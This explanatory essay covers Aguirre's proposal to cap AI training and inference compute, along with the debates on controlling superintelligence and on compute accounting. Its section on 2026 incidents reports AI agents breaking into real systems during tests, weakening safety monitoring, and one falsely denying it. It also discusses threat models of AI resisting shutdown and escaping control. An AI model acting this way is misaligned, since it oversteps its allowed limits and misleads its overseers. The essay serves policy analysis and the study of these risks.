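# Closing the gates to AGI: the plan to cap AI computation and build controllable tools instead

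## What the plan is and where it came from

In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed that governments stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and that AI developers build controllable tools instead. Governments would count the computation used for large AI systems and forbid any system that needs more than a set amount. Below that limit, developers of the most dangerous systems would have to pay for any harm the systems did, whether or not the developers had been careless, and would need to provide evidence of safety to get a licence. Aguirre calls these measures closing the "gates". He expects a large and profitable AI industry to continue under them.

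Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He co-founded and heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. FLI is best known for a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model.

### Neural networks and the computation they need

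The systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies these by the weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. The weights start out random, and so do the predictions. During training, the computer compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, works out for every weight whether a small increase would have made the error larger or smaller, and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material, such as answers that human raters preferred or problems with a checkable solution.

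Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the model makes one pass through its layers for each token it produces.

Developers don't write the resulting abilities into the program by hand, and no one can reliably identify them by inspecting the weights afterwards. In the essay's *Executive summary*, Aguirre compares this inspection to looking for thoughts by peering into a brain. Regulators under his plan therefore need something else to measure, and computation is the obvious candidate.

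The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, as litres measure an amount of water, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures a rate of flow. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction, and inference at about two. Take a model with 100 billion weights and a training text of ten trillion tokens:

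6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

A cluster of a thousand Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^18 FLOP/s. At full speed, which no real cluster sustains, it would finish the training run in six million seconds, or ten weeks. A top consumer graphics card of the same period, at 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would need almost six hundred years. Inference takes far less computation. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which that one card could perform in less than a second. Training therefore requires a very large amount of computation once, while inference requires a small amount for every token and every copy of the model. Aguirre wants to limit the total computation used for training, so that no system becomes too capable, and the rate of computation used for inference, so that none runs too fast for the people overseeing it.

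More computation makes a network more capable because it allows more weights and more training text. More weights let the network store finer patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Researchers found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training computation grows, with each tenfold increase cutting it by a roughly similar fraction. Aguirre uses these "scaling laws", and the companies' plans to raise computation by further orders of magnitude, to support his view that AGI was only years away.

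The relation between computation and capability is strongest for broad ability. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, yet it is superhuman at its one task. A cap on computation would therefore restrict general systems and hardly affect narrow ones, which suits Aguirre's purpose. He treats computation as an inexact proxy for capability, and capability as an inexact proxy for risk. He concedes that better algorithms could require lowering the cap or make it largely irrelevant.

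### AGI, tool AI and superintelligence

Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, whose initials also spell AGI. He finds the usual definition, "human-level AI", too vague to be useful because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities are meant, or how to treat the things AI already does better than anyone.

Each of the three properties can occur without the others. A bot that bids in online auctions acts on its own, but it can do nothing else and needs little skill. A small language model can attempt a recipe or a contract, but it responds only when prompted and makes many mistakes. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, plays better than its human opponents but can do nothing else. AGI, as Aguirre defines it, has all three properties at or above the level of top human experts. He calls the region where they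 overlap the "triple intersection". He argues that this combination makes people so effective, and that it would let a machine replace a person outright instead of taking over part of the job.

For legal purposes, he gives each property a working test, with examples from early 2025. The examples include MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several games, and o3, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning.

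| Property | When a system is strong in it | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | It has a wide scope, handles tasks nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, image generators |
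| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best; a general system must do so across a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

The tests are looser than the definition in one respect. The definition of AGI requires performance at the level of the top human experts, while "strong" intelligence requires only expert level, so a court would have to decide which standard to apply. The autonomy test covers what a user could easily turn a system into, as well as what the system does as sold. That clause matters a lot because the best general models still lacked autonomy when Aguirre wrote. He noted that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties and that the major companies were putting vast resources into closing the gap. Even with his definition, he says, people will disagree about whether and when AGI exists.

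Tool AI is AI that people use and control, rather than AI that competes with them or replaces them. A system qualifies if it lacks at least one of the three properties, or if its developer can guarantee that it stays controllable. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The category includes the self-driving car (autonomous but narrow), the trustworthy personal assistant of modest ability (autonomous and general but weak), and the "oracle" that answers expert questions on any subject but takes no action (general and capable but passive). Aguirre thinks tools can still be dangerous, though in the way a chainsaw is rather than a pet tiger, and he expects systems that combine two of the properties to need major efforts to manage.

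Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, is AI that far surpasses the combined expertise of humans across domains, so it should be compared with institutions instead of individuals. Aguirre gives the example of a system better at theoretical physics than the whole community of theoretical physicists. He thinks such systems could supplant companies and nations. He doubts that a clear line separates systems somewhat better than human experts from vastly better ones, which is one more reason for the plan to define its strictest limit by computation, measured in FLOP.

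### From "Close the Gates" to "Keep the Future Human"

Aguirre posted the first version of the essay in November 2023 as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, and revised it in February and September 2024. These versions used different terms, calling their target "superhuman general-purpose AI". The gates marked the point past which AI would match and then exceed people at most tasks. The remedy was almost entirely a limit on computation. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote custodian to keep working. The United States would start the scheme, and a new United Nations agency would eventually run it. One early version left the limits as unknowns, N for training and M for inference.

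Aguirre himself wrote that a limit on computation was far from a full answer to governing AI, and that progress in algorithms might one day require rules based on risk or capability.

The March 2025 version, which is much longer and has a new title, partly supplies that regime. Aguirre added the three-property definition of AGI and based a liability scheme and tiered licensing requirements on it. He wrote rules for counting computation and gave the caps starting values of 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s in operation. He replaced the UN agency with an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also expanded the argument about races between states and devoted a long chapter to tool AI, covering national security, the concentration of power, and new public institutions. Four appendices contain the technical and legal details.

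The essay has its own website, with endorsements from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Jaron Lanier on its home page. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) promoted the essay from the start, releasing a podcast episode, *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, on March 13, 2025. Aguirre has since written "Control Inversion", on why superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it, and a series called "A Better Path for AI". In a podcast on the series, FLI lists much the same remedies as before: purpose-built tools, liability, guardrails and international cooperation, along with limits on access.

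Keep The Future Human says in its *Acknowledgements* that it gives the opinions of its author, Aguirre, and that these should not be taken as an official position of FLI, "though they are compatible". The disclaimer in the earlier text also separated his opinions from the institute's, but did not say how well they agreed. FLI is closely connected to the essay. It holds the copyright in the website, and the people thanked for comments include Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who founded the institute with Aguirre. Still, the specific numbers and legal mechanisms are Aguirre's proposals, and FLI has not committed itself to them by publishing them. Aguirre wrote the earlier text without generative AI, but for the 2025 version he made limited use of Claude and ChatGPT for editing and for finding weak points. He rates the AI involvement at three out of ten, while acknowledging that no such scale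 exists.

### What governments would prohibit and what they would manage

Aguirre separates AI development that governments must prohibit from development they must manage. He mainly wants to prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the same. He would also forbid a few kinds of system that he considers dangerous by design, such as software that replicates and evolves or that tries to escape confinement. A ban needs precise definitions and practical ways to verify and enforce it. It also has to be international, because a developer banned in one country can move to another. And it has to cover building a system as well as releasing it because, Aguirre argues, a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal the model.

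Management is for powerful general systems, which already exist and raise too many borderline questions for a clear rule to settle. Aguirre relies on strong institutions to manage them, and he thinks individual countries can do a good deal without waiting for a treaty.

His *Executive summary* sets out four provisions:

- Developers would measure the computation they use to train and run large models, by a common technical standard, and report it to a public authority.
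- Governments would set hard caps on that computation, both in total and per second, and would back the law with security features in the chips themselves.
- Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability for harm, with exemptions that reward weaker, narrower or more controllable designs.
- Regulators would license AI in tiers, and would ask for the most extensive guarantees of safety and control from the most capable systems.

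The caps prohibit systems, liability and licensing manage them, and the accounting supports both. AGI falls awkwardly between prohibition and management. Aguirre says that humanity must not build it under present circumstances, and he describes the four provisions as a way to maintain a prohibition on it. Yet his licensing scheme includes a tier for systems strong in all three properties, and a developer with a good enough guarantee of control could in principle get approval there. The plan forbids superintelligence through the caps, and only systems above them are banned outright. AGI below the caps stays legal, but on terms so demanding that Aguirre expects, and hopes, that companies will not pursue it until they can show that it is safe.

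*A Narrow Path*, an earlier proposal with similar aims, is stricter than Aguirre's plan. It would channel all frontier AI development through a single international body and use categorical bans where Aguirre uses graduated restrictions. He endorses it too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

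## The case for forgoing AGI, and the case for building it

Aguirre asks governments and companies to give up a technology that many of its developers expect to cure most diseases. His main reason is that AGI would not stay under its builders' control, so even the winner of a race would gain nothing lasting. Those who want to build AGI think people can keep it under control, or can learn how as they go, and that every year of waiting means deaths AGI could have prevented.

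### How the builders would lose control

In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre describes two ways people could lose control of AI systems: the systems take it, or people hand it to them. The first comes from problems with alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match people's. Training rewards a model for acceptable behaviour, but Aguirre argues that nobody has a method, even in theory, for making it care about the values behind that behaviour. He compares it to a psychopath who knows what behaviour others expect and complies while it suits him. Almost any goal also gives a capable agent a reason to acquire resources, resist shutdown and influence what people believe about it. Companies that pursue only profit lobby against regulation and keep secrets for much the same reason.

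People can hand over control to an AGI that isn't hostile. A chief executive whose rivals use AGI to make faster and better decisions has to use it too. Its advice keeps proving good, but the executive understands less and less of how the system arrived at it, and eventually does nothing but approve what it recommends.

Aguirre developed the argument in *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 6 November 2025. In *Control Inversion* he lists five properties that make up "meaningful human control". People must be able to:

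- comprehend what the system is doing
- change its goals
- set boundaries on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

Control in this sense is different from alignment. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Aguirre gave the example of employees who disagree with their chief executive about politics and much else but still do what the executive says. They are under control without being aligned. A trustee who ignores everything a child asks for may still be aligned with the child's interests and look after the child's money very well. Aguirre thinks developers have to worry about both control and alignment.

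Aguirre gives three arguments that nobody could have this kind of control over a superintelligence. One is that control is a contest, because a system whose goals differ from its overseers' has a reason to avoid correction. A superintelligence would be faster than its overseers and better at strategy, so he expects people to lose, whatever constraints they start with.

Aguirre argues that even if alignment worked and the system wanted to help, the difference in speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company, so that a company year takes about a week of her life. In Clark's (2025) account of the analogy in *Import AI 435*, even well-meaning staff would work around her and move as much authority as they could to someone who could use it in real time. Clark, who works at Anthropic,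 a company trying to build very powerful AI, finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

The last argument is that the conditions under which people are building AI work against careful control, even where engineers know how to provide it. Companies and states race each other, customers save money by delegating more to AI, and copies of a system may spread out of reach.

The slow executive has lost control, but if the company's goals really match hers, she could be richer and happier than before. Aguirre concedes that a world of powerful, uncontrolled AI might be a good one for people to live in, but he objects that people would no longer govern it. Someone could accept the analogy without valuing self-government as he does.

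These arguments concern superintelligence, but the plan would have people forgo AGI, which only has to match top experts. Aguirre argues that the step from AGI to superintelligence would be short, because even a modestly superhuman system would have several ways to improve itself. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that where progress depends on experiments, each test takes a certain time however clever the experimenter is, so major breakthroughs take months to years and any "explosion" of competence is slow. This limit is tighter in biology than in AI research, where many experiments are software that runs in hours, although the largest training runs take much longer.

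Aguirre allows one possible route to a controlled superintelligence. Developers could use formal verification, mathematically proving that a program has certain properties, and expand the system's abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require them to reverse nearly all their current priorities.

### What Ashby's law proves

*Control Inversion* draws on results from control theory. Arguments of this kind often use the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956.

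Ashby pictured a regulator trying to hold some quantity steady while disturbances push it around. Suppose there are eight possible disturbances and the regulator has two possible responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then each outcome can come about in at most two ways, once under each response, so the eight disturbances must lead to at least four outcomes. A regulator that wants a single outcome every time needs eight responses. If we measure variety by logarithms, the law is:

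variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

In the example, that is 3 bits minus 1 bit, or 2 bits.

If no single response can deal with many disturbances at once, the law seems to imply that people can't control an AI that can do far more things than they have responses for. But a fuse has one response that protects a house against many different faults, and it works without any model of the circuit. An off switch or a locked room works the same way, so the law doesn't rule out emergency shutdown or coarse limits on behaviour. It matters much more for detailed steering, where each situation calls for its own correction. People can also use machines to multiply their responses, as pilots do with an autopilot, though they then have to trust the machines.

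A fuse works because the circuit does nothing to bypass it. Once a system can disable its off switch, copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operator not to act, each of those moves is another disturbance the operator must be able to counter. The law therefore supports Aguirre only if control is already adversarial, which is the premise of his first argument.

### Control by limiting what AI can reach

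In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Developers have to turn new methods into products, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. This happens slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a contest with a superior mind. They think the danger lies more in power, the ability to change the world, than in intelligence, and that people can decide how much power to grant. They would keep control with methods engineers already use: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, and giving each system only the access its task requires.

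Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose policies that restrict who can build capable AI. They expect such restrictions to fail because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. While the restrictions lasted, a few permitted developers would hold a great deal of power, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone at once. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Governments would require incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Much of this would help whether or not superintelligence is near, but a cap on AI would be a serious mistake if it is not.

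*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* proposes a similar remedy. It argues that even a superintelligent manipulator needs someone to give it access to critical infrastructure, and that institutions can make this hard by requiring several people to authorise an action or by using physical keys. But it concedes that these barriers can't stop an agent that gets around them before anyone responds and acts as soon as it gains control. This is a particular problem in purely digital settings, such as financial transfers at machine speed or an attack on cloud systems with stolen credentials. A growing share of what people want AI agents to do takes place in such settings.

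Formal authority doesn't guarantee control either. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), overseers need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. An organisation may have the right to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going afterwards. People don't need to approve every action, though. They can set permissions beforehand, use automated monitors to detect violations, and rehearse the response. This partly answers the slow-executive analogy, since a slow executive can still set a spending limit in advance, but the limit only helps if the company can't change it without her approval.

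### The incidents of 2026

Several developers reported in 2026 that their agents had acted outside their tests or tasks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, including one that then falsely denied having done so.

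In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

These cases are evidence about behavioural boundaries, the third of Aguirre's five properties. The models did not reliably stay within the limits their developers intended, and in the British replay accurate information about the target did not help. In Anthropic's cases, an ordinary human mistake also caused the outer barrier to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call that an argument for better engineering. Aguirre could reply that people will keep making such mistakes while AI systems get better at exploiting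 them.

None of these reports describes a system that people couldn't shut down, or one that was gathering power for its own long-term ends. The models were mostly doing assigned tasks by unacceptable means. They were also well short of superintelligence, so neither their failures nor a year without incidents would settle whether a superintelligence can be controlled. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the ability to prevent a critical incident now offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

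### Earlier cures and the option to wait

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, even allowing for the time that experiments and clinical trials take. A few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and Amodei thought that large numbers of AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He hoped for an end to most infectious diseases and cancers, a doubling of the human lifespan, and economic growth of perhaps 20% a year in developing countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he wrote at length about the dangers, but still held that stopping was unrealistic because others would carry on.

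In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks tool AI used by human scientists would still deliver most of the benefits, and that cures would be of little use in a world that AI had helped push into war or collapse.

He also replies that if some great benefit does require AGI, people can wait until they know how to build it safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefit. But if they rush and fail, there may be nobody left to try again.

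The weak point is "almost everyone", because at present death rates about one in thirteen people now alive would die during a ten-year wait, and a large share would die during a fifty-year wait. For them, the delay is as irreversible as a disaster. The option may also be lost if a less careful developer builds AGI in the meantime, or if a war or an engineered disease strikes first. The asymmetry is therefore a good argument for waiting some time, but it doesn't show how long.

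### What a ten-year delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That makes 62 million a year out of 8.2 billion, or some 0.75%. Suppose AGI would prevent half of those deaths. A ten-year delay would then cost 310 million lives, which is 3.8% of the people now alive. Extinction would kill all of them. Counting only the present population, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 3.8 percentage points. In general:

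break-even cut in risk = (deaths AGI would prevent each year × years of delay) ÷ people alive

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Break-even cut in extinction risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AGI would prevent half of deaths; ten-year delay | 3.8 |
| AGI would prevent all deaths | 7.6 |
| AGI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.8 |
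| Tool AI would prevent half as many deaths as AGI | 1.9 |
| AGI would also remove other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 4.8 |
| Count years of life: 15 lost per ordinary death, 40 per person in an extinction | 1.4 |
| Count 100 billion future people as well | 0.3 |

The row on years of life is based on today's lifespans. Most people who die are old, so an ordinary death takes away fewer years on average than a death in an extinction that also kills the young. But if AGI could reverse ageing, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose as much as anyone, and the figure would return to about 3.8. A lag between AGI and its cures hardly matters, because delaying AGI by ten years would still push the cures back ten years.

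On the first row's assumptions, a ten-year wait must cut the risk of extinction by 3.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, which would be impossible if building AGI now carried only a 2% risk. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, gives comparable results. It finds that risks of a few per cent could surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept still higher risks. Better safety techniques might then lead them to launch sooner, so the total risk might not fall.

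### Bostrom's models of when to launch

Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about AI, now argues that building AGI fairly soon would often be best for people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery and will die of the disease without it. Others have compared building AGI to Russian roulette, but a person can safely decline to play that.

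His simplest model sets an average remaining life of 40 years without superintelligence against 1,400 years with it. The larger figure is how long people would live on average if they always died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The 97% is the point where the average breaks even, and near it the average comes almost entirely from a small chance of an enormously long life. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so some of his later models give each additional year less weight.

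Those models ask when to launch instead of whether to. Waiting another year pays if safety research lowers the risk by more than the wait costs. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before a launch, m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one, and P the present risk of catastrophe. If all years of life count equally, it is best to keep waiting as long as

yearly fall in P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The first term on the right is the chance of dying during the year and so missing a launch that would have gone well. The second is a small credit for the year of ordinary life that everyone gets by waiting. Bostrom uses one in 40 for m₀ and one in 1,400 for m₁, which gives these waits:

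| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom observes that very slow and very fast research both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little if research is slow and soon achieves all it can if research is fast. He also finds that valuing the near future above the distant future usually lengthens the best wait before launch, while a better quality of life after AGI shortens it, as does giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor.

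His death rate makes a large difference, however. One in 40 is 2.5% a year, or 205 million deaths, more than three times the actual number. Forty years is a reasonable average for the time people have left, but most people alive today are young, so most of the deaths are decades away. A constant rate counts many of those deaths too early, which overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate of 0.75% raises the best wait from eight months to about eleven years, or roughly ten after allowing for the ageing of the people now alive.

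Bostrom also leaves out future generations. He showed in 2003 that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general case for acceleration. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, and meant to examine one part of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads both Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

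### Whether waiting would make AGI safer

All these calculations are based on the assumption that delay reduces the risk. Many developers think safety research requires the systems themselves, so a long halt would leave researchers without the material they need to learn from. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that releasing increasingly strong models lets people find and correct faults while the stakes are still fairly low.

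Bostrom builds a version of this idea into his models. He assumes moderate progress before AGI exists, when researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He then assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five, so such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

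The model assumes a burst of progress after AGI arrives, which Aguirre would dispute. He wants to halt development before AGI, partly because there would be pressure to use a finished system. Bostrom's plan works only if the developer can resist that pressure and the system stays confined while people study it. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Learning step by step also depends on each generation of systems failing in similar ways to the last. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Speaking with Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026, he discussed the leading companies' plans to train models to have good character, use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and monitor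 them closely. Irving thinks the combination could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. According to the episode's summary, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he expects full superintelligence in two to three years and wants governments to slow the race now. He thinks they could, because the agreement would only need to include the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China.

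## How computation would be counted and capped

Under Aguirre's caps, companies would have strong reasons to understate the computation behind their AI systems. A developer could train a huge model, use it to write the training text for a small one, and report only the computation used to train the small one. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes an accounting standard meant to prevent this, one that starts with a model's output and works backwards.

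### From an output back to its causes

The "compute causal graph" of an AI model's output, such as an answer to a question, is the set of all digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes the computation the model ran to write the answer, the training that set its weights, and the processing that prepared its training text. If another AI wrote part of that text, the graph also includes that AI's training. Whoever does the counting has to assume that an earlier computation mattered unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't.

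Aguirre uses the graph to define three quantities:

- **Training Compute** is all the computation in the causal graph of a neural network, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning.
- **Output Compute** is all the computation in the causal graph of one output. It includes the Training Compute of every network that contributed, plus the operations that produced the output itself.
- **Inference Compute Rate** is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

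For a single network trained on human-written text, Training Compute is the figure developers already report. It differs from that figure when AI generates the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations before each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would therefore miss more than 99% of the computation.

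### Fine-tuning and distillation

A fine-tuned model inherits the Training Compute of the original, and the developer adds the computation used to fine-tune it and to prepare the data. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3, a large model from Meta, took about 1% as much computation as its initial training. But a small firm that adapts a freely downloadable model near the cap would also have a model near the cap, however little computation it added.

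Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so that the student gains much of the teacher's ability with little computation of its own. Under the proposed standard, the student's total includes the computation used to train both models.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with a trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens. The teacher then writes 10 trillion tokens of practice text, and a program keeps the better half. Finally, the developer trains a student with 20 billion weights on the 5 trillion tokens that are left. At six operations per weight per token for training and two for inference, the computation is:

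- training the teacher: 6 × 10^12 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^26 FLOP
- writing the practice text: 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP
- training the student: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The student's Training Compute is the sum, about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or a thousand times what its own training took. The compute used for the discarded half of the practice text counts too, because different results for that half could have changed what the program kept. If the developer distils ten students from the same teacher, each student's figure includes all of the teacher's training, so adding the figures together would count that training ten times.

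In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) use the term "distillation loophole" for leaving the teacher model's training out of the count. (Schreier works at FLI, and the paper thanks Aguirre for feedback.) They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. DeepSeek made it partly by distilling a more powerful model, R1, whose training the budget leaves out. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a variant in which the developer never releases the teacher. A regulator who looks only at products on the market would then miss the teacher, so the rule works only if someone also checks what developers train in private.

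### Where a person cuts the chain

Without a stopping point, the causal graph could grow almost indefinitely. The web contains a lot of text that chatbots wrote or helped to write, so the count for a new model trained on it would include the training of many earlier models. Aguirre therefore ends the count "where a human has provided a significant change to the input". He adds that if a developer trains several models and uses human judgement to discard some, the computation used to train the discarded models doesn't count towards the one that remains.

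He doesn't define "significant". A journalist who rewrites half of a chatbot's draft has presumably changed it significantly, and one who corrects the spelling presumably hasn't, but a lot of writing falls in between. Developers who collect text from the web usually can't tell how much a writer changed a draft or which model wrote it.

The discarded trials raise a different difficulty, because picking one model out of ten doesn't change the model. Suppose each of the ten took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If an employee picks the winner from the test scores, the developer reports 2 × 10^26, but if a program makes the same choice from the same scores, the strict causal definition counts all ten runs, or 2 × 10^27. A company could therefore avoid reporting most of its computation by paying someone to make the final choice. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches in either case, since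 leaving them out lets developers hide a large part of their work.

With training text, the cut-off is harder to abuse if regulators require a person to read and change the material. At five tokens a second, reading the student's 5 trillion tokens would take about 140,000 working years. But if regulators accept a person's approval of the whole dataset based on a sample, the teacher's computation is not counted.

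Automating research raises the amount of computation counted towards a model. When an AI agent plans the experiments and chooses among the results, no person interrupts the chain of computation, so every failed experiment counts towards the final model. Two laboratories could build identical models and report very different totals because one has people do more of this work.

### How the European Union counts

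The European Union already has a computation threshold. Under its AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the presumption is wrong. If the presumption stands, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Aguirre's cap, by contrast, would make a system that exceeded it illegal.

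In its non-binding guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) starts from the principle, close to Aguirre's, that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. But the guidelines exempt the training of a parent (or "teacher") model used in distillation. An earlier consultation draft from the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, didn't have that exemption, and Casper and colleagues understood the draft to include teacher models.

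The table applies the three approaches to the student from the earlier example, assuming that the developer also trained nine similar students that a person then discarded.

| Activity | FLOP | Aguirre | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^26 | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Writing the practice text | 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts if the text stays private | Counts |
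| Training the student | 6 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training the nine discarded students | 5.4 × 10^24 | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count | Counts |
| Total | | 6.2 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25, or 6 × 10^23 if the text is public | 6.3 × 10^26 |

The Commission leaves out public synthetic text because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This is practical, but it seems to let a developer cut its counted computation from twice the EU threshold to well below it by publishing the practice text. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but suggest closing this gap by counting anything the developer itself released within, say, the previous six months.

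The European Commission applies a similar human cut-off, letting developers leave out computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a better training method. The Commission can tolerate some gaps in its count because it may also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. Under Aguirre's plan, a student model whose count fell below the cap would still be subject to the liability and licensing rules, but not the ban.

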